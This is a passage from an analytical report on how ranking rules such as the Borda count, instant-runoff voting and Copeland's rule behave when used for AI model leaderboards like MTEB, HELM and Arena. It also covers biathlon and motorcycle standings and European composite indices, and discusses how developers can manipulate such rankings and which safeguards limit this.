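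The medians over all models also overstate the protection against cheating by developers whose models are already near the top. These developers have more to gain from cheating. For the strongest quarter of models on MMLU, cheating on 21 subjects is typically enough to finish first under mean win rate, only three more than under pairwise majority. On BBH, 22 models could finish first by cheating on at most five tasks under mean win rate, compared with 15 under pairwise majority and 44 under the arithmetic mean.

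### Clones and near-clones

The second way to manipulate the ranking is to enter more models. A clone of a system is one that ranks next to it on every metric. In the example table, C is a clone of B because it comes directly below B on all five metrics. Adding C gives B an extra point on every metric but gives A an extra point only on the three quality metrics, so B leads with C in the table and A leads without it.

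In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that removing a clone should never change the result, except that one clone may take over the other's win. The Borda count fails this test. Two rules that pass it are:

- Instant-runoff voting removes the candidate with the fewest first places and recounts until one is left.
- Ranked pairs accepts the head-to-head results in order of their margins, starting with the widest, and skips any that would complete a cycle.

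Both rules rank A first in the example with or without C.

Exact clones are rare when there are many ballots, so *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) also studies pairs that are adjacent on at least 80% of ballots but not on all. It uses real rankings from local elections in Scotland, figure skating judges, and discussion groups in which five people each ranked four statements. The table shows how often removing one member of a pair changed the result in a way that Tideman's condition forbids.

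| Pairs | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion groups, exact clones | 0% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Discussion groups, near-clones | 15% | 17% | 29% | 27% |
| Scottish elections, near-clones | 6% | 6% | 16% | 16% |
| Figure skating, near-clones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the discussion groups, the Borda count failed about twice as often as instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, and in the Scottish elections it failed nearly three times as often. No rule failed for near-clones in figure skating, because clones matter mainly in close contests and the best skater usually won clearly.

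Each discussion group had five ballots and four candidates, the same size as the example table. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the groups, compared with 17.3% of random sets of ballots of that size, so a small table of metrics may well contain some by accident. None of the Scottish elections had exact clones, but almost all the near-clones were from the same party. Models from the same developer may be similarly alike, although Delemazure didn't test any benchmarks.

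Removing a losing candidate could change the Borda count winner in 22% of the discussion groups and 16% of the Scottish elections. The figures were 10% and 7% for instant-runoff voting, and 5% and 2% for ranked pairs.

Switching to another rule reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can handle every pair of near-clones. Suppose 50 ballots rank X, Y, Z, another 50 rank Z, Y, X, and one ranks X, Z, Y. Y and Z are exact clones, while X and Y are adjacent on all but one ballot.

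- If X wins, removing it should make its near-clone Y the winner, but Z beats Y by 51 to 50.
- If Y wins, removing it should make Z the winner, but X beats Z by 51 to 50.
- If Z wins, removing it should make Y the winner, but X beats Y by 51 to 50.

The alternatives also have costs of their own. Instant-runoff voting isn't monotonic, and ranked pairs, which always elects the Condorcet winner, isn't consistent.

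### Ratings fitted to pairwise votes

Some leaderboards show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that strengths fitted this way put the alternatives in Borda order if every pair is equally likely to be compared. Here the Borda count of an alternative is its average probability of being preferred to another. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a version for a finite number of votes. If each pair of models receives s votes, the best-fitting strengths R satisfy

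wins of model j = sum over all rivals k of s / (1 + e^(R_k − R_j)).

The right-hand side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for j. A stronger model has more predicted wins than a weaker one, so ordering models by strength gives the same ranking as ordering them by wins. With unequal numbers of votes, a model could win more often just by facing weaker opponents.

Using public voting data and simulations, *Leaderboard Hacking* and a study by Hays and colleagues found that adding entrants changed the positions of other models in rankings fitted to such votes.

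### Safeguards and what they cost

One safeguard is a fixed reference field, in which systems earn points only for beating systems on a set list. A new entrant then can't change anyone else's total. However, someone has to choose the list, and that choice can decide the winner. B leads A by 10 points to 8 if the list is C and D, but they tie at 5 if it contains only D, because both beat D on every metric. Any list produces such ties as it ages and new systems beat every reference on every metric. Updating the list restores the differences between them but can change the order of systems whose results haven't changed.

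Organisers could also limit the number of entries per developer. If B and C had the same developer and only B could enter, A would win. Excluding C would be no loss, since B beats it on every metric, but a limit would also exclude smaller models that are cheaper or faster than the developer's best one. The organisers would have to decide whether two companies that adapt the same open model count as one developer.

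Banning only exact duplicates would be easier to justify but wouldn't solve the problem. If an exact copy of B entered instead of C, and each tie earned half a point, B would gain 2.5 points and A would gain 3, so A would stay ahead. A slightly weaker version of B does help B, and a developer may have good reasons to release one.

Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, let any developer submit as many public and private variants as the site had capacity for. Arena defended this policy by explaining that larger companies submit more models because they develop more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports 43 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, including 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. Under rules that Arena updated in April 2026, a model tested before release must be identical to the one the developer later releases, and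 must become public within two weeks of its score. These rules stop developers from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but they don't limit how many models enter.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance, and that no model receive a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. In their simulations, clones brought almost no benefit under this rule, and the overall ranking became more accurate unless the developers' own rankings were very poor. One drawback is that an unlucky result for one model can lower the score of another that did better. A developer may therefore misreport its ranking to protect a model that could win a category such as models with openly available weights. Applying the rule separately within each category removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in different orders in different categories.

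This safeguard works against gains from chance, so it wouldn't prevent the reversal in the example. The developer of B and C would truthfully rank B first, B would keep its 12 points, and A would still lose.

*Leaderboard Hacking* tests weights, modelled on the Dowdall rule (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), that make wins by highly ranked models count for more. These weights reduced the largest gain from added entrants to 8 places, from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Dowdall points would keep A ahead of B with or without C, but they lack the equal steps that many of the Borda count's proven properties depend on. They were also slightly less stable than Borda points in the *Vote'n'Rank* test on GLUE.

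None of these measures prevents training on test data. Giving every model the same practice on a task before testing it, known as train-before-test, makes such training less useful. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training set. With this version, the rankings of models on two mathematics benchmarks became much more similar to each other. Practice can offset one model's greater familiarity with a type of question, but probably not its memory of the exact answers. The organisers have to train every model, which requires access that some companies may refuse. The results also describe the models after extra training instead of the versions people use.

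## Borda-type rankings in use: leaderboards, sport and composite indices

Several organisations already rank competitors by position, and their records show what happened when competitors entered or left, or when people disliked the result. We can learn from these records whether a failure of the rule has ever deprived anyone of a title and which outcomes users will tolerate, but not which rule is right, because people sometimes accept bad rules and complain about good ones.

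### MTEB: one vote per task

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) has a public leaderboard for text-embedding models. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. It ranks models by a Borda count, treating each task as a voter, and reports average scores next to the ranks. It handles ties with the tournament version of the count, which normally gives a model half a point for each rival it ties with.

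They say they use the Borda count because it has proved more robust for comparing language systems, citing Colombo and colleagues. That evidence mainly concerns changes to the tasks and doesn't cover changes to the set of models, which matter just as much for a leaderboard that supports over 300 models and takes submissions from outside developers.

The Borda order and the order by average score already differed in the 2025 paper, which compared 12 models on 132 multilingual tasks. The model multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with 830 points and an average score of 52.0, while multilingual-e5-small came seventh with 784 points and an average of 55.5. A few very low scores for the first model could explain this. In a separate test on Indian languages, it scored 44.2 at matching translated sentences, while the second scored 73.7. A gap of that size counts in full in an average, but in a Borda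 count of 12 models it can lower a model by at most 11 places on that task.

A later case affected first place. Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, give the top of the multilingual leaderboard on 21 October 2025.

| Model | Borda votes | Average over 131 tasks | Average over 9 task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 39,573 | 69.46 | 61.09 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 39,368 | 68.37 | 59.59 |
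| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39,364 | 70.58 | 61.69 |

The Qwen model would rank first by average score. Babakhin and colleagues defend the leaderboard's use of the Borda count, which puts a model from their employer, NVIDIA, first. They argue that high scores on a few tasks can inflate an average, whereas the Borda count rewards consistent results on all 131 tasks.

The numbers in the table give this argument little support. NVIDIA's model beat an average of 302.1 rivals per task and Qwen's beat 300.5, so the lead that Babakhin and colleagues call significant is about 1.6 places per task. With more than 300 models, a single task could produce that whole lead, since a model that falls from 1st to 210th place on one task loses 209 votes. Qwen's lead in the average score adds up to about 147 points over all tasks, so no single task scored from 0 to 100 could produce it. Qwen's model also had the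 higher average in five of the nine task types, including retrieval and classification. These averages don't show how many tasks each model won, but they don't suggest that Qwen's strength was confined to a few areas.

Ranks therefore limit the influence of one bad result much less on a large leaderboard than in the example table of four systems.

The Borda count and the average score often agree. Babakhin and colleagues trained a smaller model with four training objectives, and both rules ranked the four versions in the same order. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, ranks 93 models by their average over 22 tasks, and its leader, gemini-embedding-001, also comes first under the Borda count. The choice of tasks left more doubt about the ranking than the choice of rule did. When the tasks were redrawn at random, the leader stayed first in 66% of draws, and only about 3%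 of neighbouring models were clearly separated.

MTEB's users have objected to another feature of the leaderboard. As Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, recount, it at first showed only models that had trained on none of the benchmark's datasets, or whose training data was unknown. Users complained that this hid good models whose developers had been honest about their data. The maintainers now report the share of the benchmark's datasets that a model has not trained on:

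zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training)/(all benchmark datasets).

The complaint shows that users won't accept a rule that penalises disclosure, but it isn't evidence for or against the Borda count. However, recounting the votes without the hidden models could change the Borda order of the remaining models.

### HELM: from win rates to average scores

Stanford's HELM originally ranked language models by mean win rate, which gives the Borda order when there are no ties. Liang, Mai and colleagues used it again in *HELM Lite*, a smaller version released about a year after the first. They granted that a plain average is easy to understand and means something on its own. But HELM Lite measures some tasks by exact matches and translation by overlap with a reference text, and they considered it dubious to average such different quantities. A win rate has the same meaning on every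 task, though they acknowledged that it depends on the full set of models and can't be interpreted without them.

GPT-4 came first overall, although five other models each did best on at least one task. Liang and colleagues warned against reading too much into the ranking, since the best model depends on the use.

The original HELM measured robustness and fairness by changing the test questions slightly. HELM Lite leaves these measures out because their results had closely followed accuracy. If we dropped accuracy under perturbation from the example table for the same reason, B's lead over A would grow from one point to two.

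Stanford CRFM's later leaderboard, *HELM Arabic* (2025), which covers seven Arabic benchmarks, reports a mean score instead. The announcement explains four decisions about method, such as using Arabic letters for the answer options, but gives no reason for using the mean. One plausible reason is that a model's mean score stays the same when other models join, which avoids the disadvantage that Liang and colleagues had named.

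The change probably made no difference to first place. Arabic.AI LLM-X had the highest mean and the best result on six of the seven benchmarks. Even against a rival that came second on those six and first on the seventh, it would win a Borda count by finishing sixth or better on the seventh. (Its developer, Arabic.AI, also helped to produce the leaderboard.)

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available but add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. New entrants can therefore no longer change the published win rates, but the rankings will become less useful as their models age.

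### A biathlon trophy that changed hands

Kaisa Mäkäräinen lost her one-point lead over Darya Domracheva in the 2014/15 biathlon pursuit standings when Ekaterina Glazyrina was disqualified. Kondratev and colleagues show that Glazyrina was only tenth overall, with 190 points, but had come second in one of the seven races, in which Domracheva was 13th. In April 2018, an anti-doping panel disqualified all Glazyrina's results from December 2013 to February 2017, according to the ruling on doping.nl. This brought Domracheva level on points with Mäkäräinen, and she won the tie-break with four race wins to two.

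The International Biathlon Union (IBU) changed the official table in March 2019, the Belarusian state news agency BelTA reported. In August the IBU's first vice president presented the trophy to Domracheva, who had already retired (BelTA, *Darya Domracheva awarded 2014/15 Small Crystal Globe in Pursuit*, 2019).

Unlike Borda points, biathlon's points have larger steps near the top. We can recount the seven races under other rules.

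| Rule | With Glazyrina | Without Glazyrina |
|---|---|---|
| Official points | Mäkäräinen, 348 to 347 | Domracheva, on race wins after 348 each |
| Borda points | Mäkäräinen, by 3 points | Mäkäräinen, by 2 points |
| Most race wins | Domracheva, 4 to 2 | Domracheva, 4 to 2 |

Borda points would have kept the trophy with Mäkäräinen, and counting wins would have given it to Domracheva from the start. The official points lay between these two rules, so they produced a near-tie. Borda points are still not safe in general, since Mäkäräinen also lost a point under them when Glazyrina was removed. Removing a competitor who was never close to winning a real title can therefore change who wins it.

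The union dealt differently with a similar case from the season before. Mäkäräinen had won the 2013/14 overall title by five points. After Olga Zaitseva was disqualified from nine competitions, the recount put Tora Berger four points ahead. The IBU declared both women winners and awarded two trophies. It reasoned that nobody could recreate the circumstances each would have faced in the last races, and that clean athletes shouldn't suffer for others' doping offences.

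The first part of that argument is about tactics. Athletes who know they are a few points behind may take more risks, so the recount applies new standings to races they ran under the old ones. This matters less for a table of measurements, because a model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't depend on its rank. But a developer who uses a leaderboard to decide what to improve is also responding to the standings, as the athletes are.

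### A motorcycle champion without a win

Emilio Alzamora won the 1999 125cc motorcycle championship without winning any of its 16 races. Riders earned 25, 20, 16, 13, 11 and 10 points for the first six places, then one point fewer for each place down to 1 for 15th. Alzamora came second five times and third five times, and failed to score once. He finished with 227 points, one more than Marco Melandri, who won five races but failed to score in four.

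These points already favoured winners much more than equal steps would have. With 15 points for first place down to 1 for 15th, Alzamora would have won by 180 to 158. Under a medal table, Melandri would have been champion, because he and Masao Azuma had five wins each but Melandri also had two second places and Azuma had none.

Whether the result was a failure depends on what the title is for. Kondratev and colleagues regard it as a fair reward for consistent riding, but point out that spectators pay to see riders try to win. Bernie Ecclestone, the former chief executive of the Formula One Group, considered it unacceptable for someone to become world champion without winning a race and proposed replacing the points with a medal table.

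### Why organisers choose steeper points

When the points gap between adjacent places is always the same, as in the Borda count, a driver gains as much by moving from second to first as from tenth to ninth. If overtaking the leader risks a crash, the driver in second may settle for that place. Larger gaps near the top make the attempt more worthwhile, which helps sell tickets.

Very steep points also have a drawback. Under the medal table, a driver who wins more than half of a season's races is champion regardless of the other results, so the last races may take place in front of empty stands. Kondratev and colleagues, who show six different points lists used since 1950, suggest that this conflict between exciting races and an exciting season could explain why Formula One has changed its points so often.

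Some organisers have reason to prefer smaller points gaps between finishing positions. Those running a youth league, for example, may want drivers to finish without injury or damage to their cars.

Kondratev and colleagues turn such aims into points with a single number, λ. If x is an athlete's performance in an event, its value to the organiser is

- x, if λ = 1
- λ^x, if λ is above 1.

When λ is 1, only average performance matters. When λ is above 1, each extra unit of performance multiplies the value by λ, so one outstanding result can make up for several poor ones. The points for a place are then its average value in past events. In the Diamond League 100 metres, where first place is worth 100 points, second place drops from 73 points to 51 when λ rises from 1 to 100. (That isn't as extreme as it sounds, because the unit is a whole second.)

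The PGA Tour's points in golf fit a λ of about 1.4 per stroke, so its organisers act as if they value exceptional rounds. Biathlon's points increase more steeply near the top, but they still closely match λ = 1 because the leading finishers are further apart in performance. The organisers needn't have a special preference for winners. The Diamond League uses Borda points, which nearly match λ = 1 on its results.

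The points that organisers chose suggest what they want from a contest. This evidence applies to combining metrics only if the person building the ranking has similar aims. Someone choosing software for daily use gains nothing from an exciting contest, but may still want larger point gaps between the top ranks if the best systems are far ahead of the rest.

### European guidance on composite indices

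A composite index combines indicators, such as debt and unemployment, into one ranking of countries. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre trains people to build these indices, and its slides by Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna cover nine methods, including the Borda count.

They note that methods based on ranks don't require rescaling the indicators and aren't distorted by outliers. These methods can also combine numbers with grades such as "good" or "very bad", which have no natural average. However, they note that using ranks loses part of the numerical information. They object to the Borda count in particular because it is "highly dependent on irrelevant alternatives", and they warn that rank reversals occur often and create a high risk of manipulation.

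Their evidence for this warning is the same seven-ballot example that Brams and Fishburn use, in which removing the last-placed candidate reverses the order of the others. The example proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are frequent in real indices. An index of EU members is also probably harder to manipulate than an open leaderboard, because a country can't enter several weaker copies of itself.

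Another example in the slides shows how far the methods can disagree even on a small table of four pupils' marks in mathematics, science and history.

| Pupil | Marks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | 10, 8, 9 | 9.00 | 8.96 | 7 | 3 |
| Howard | 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.5 | 0 |
| John | 3, 4, 10 | 5.67 | 4.93 | 4 | −1 |
| Amy | 2, 10, 6 | 6.00 | 4.93 | 3.5 | −2 |

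Albert is first under every method. John is second under the Borda count but last by arithmetic mean, and Howard beats him in two subjects out of three. If Amy were left out, John and Howard would tie at 2 Borda points each.

Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna present Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories minus defeats, as the practical solution. The rule approximates the Kemeny ranking and takes almost no time to compute, but they caution that pairwise methods work poorly with few units.

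In their realistic example, however, the Borda count would have done equally well. The example ranks eight EU countries on four indicators of public finances from 2013. Adding up each country's head-to-head results gives the Borda order Sweden, Romania, Slovakia, Poland, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Malta, Portugal. Copeland's rule gives the same order, except that Slovakia and Poland tie on victories minus defeats, and the slides list Slovakia first.
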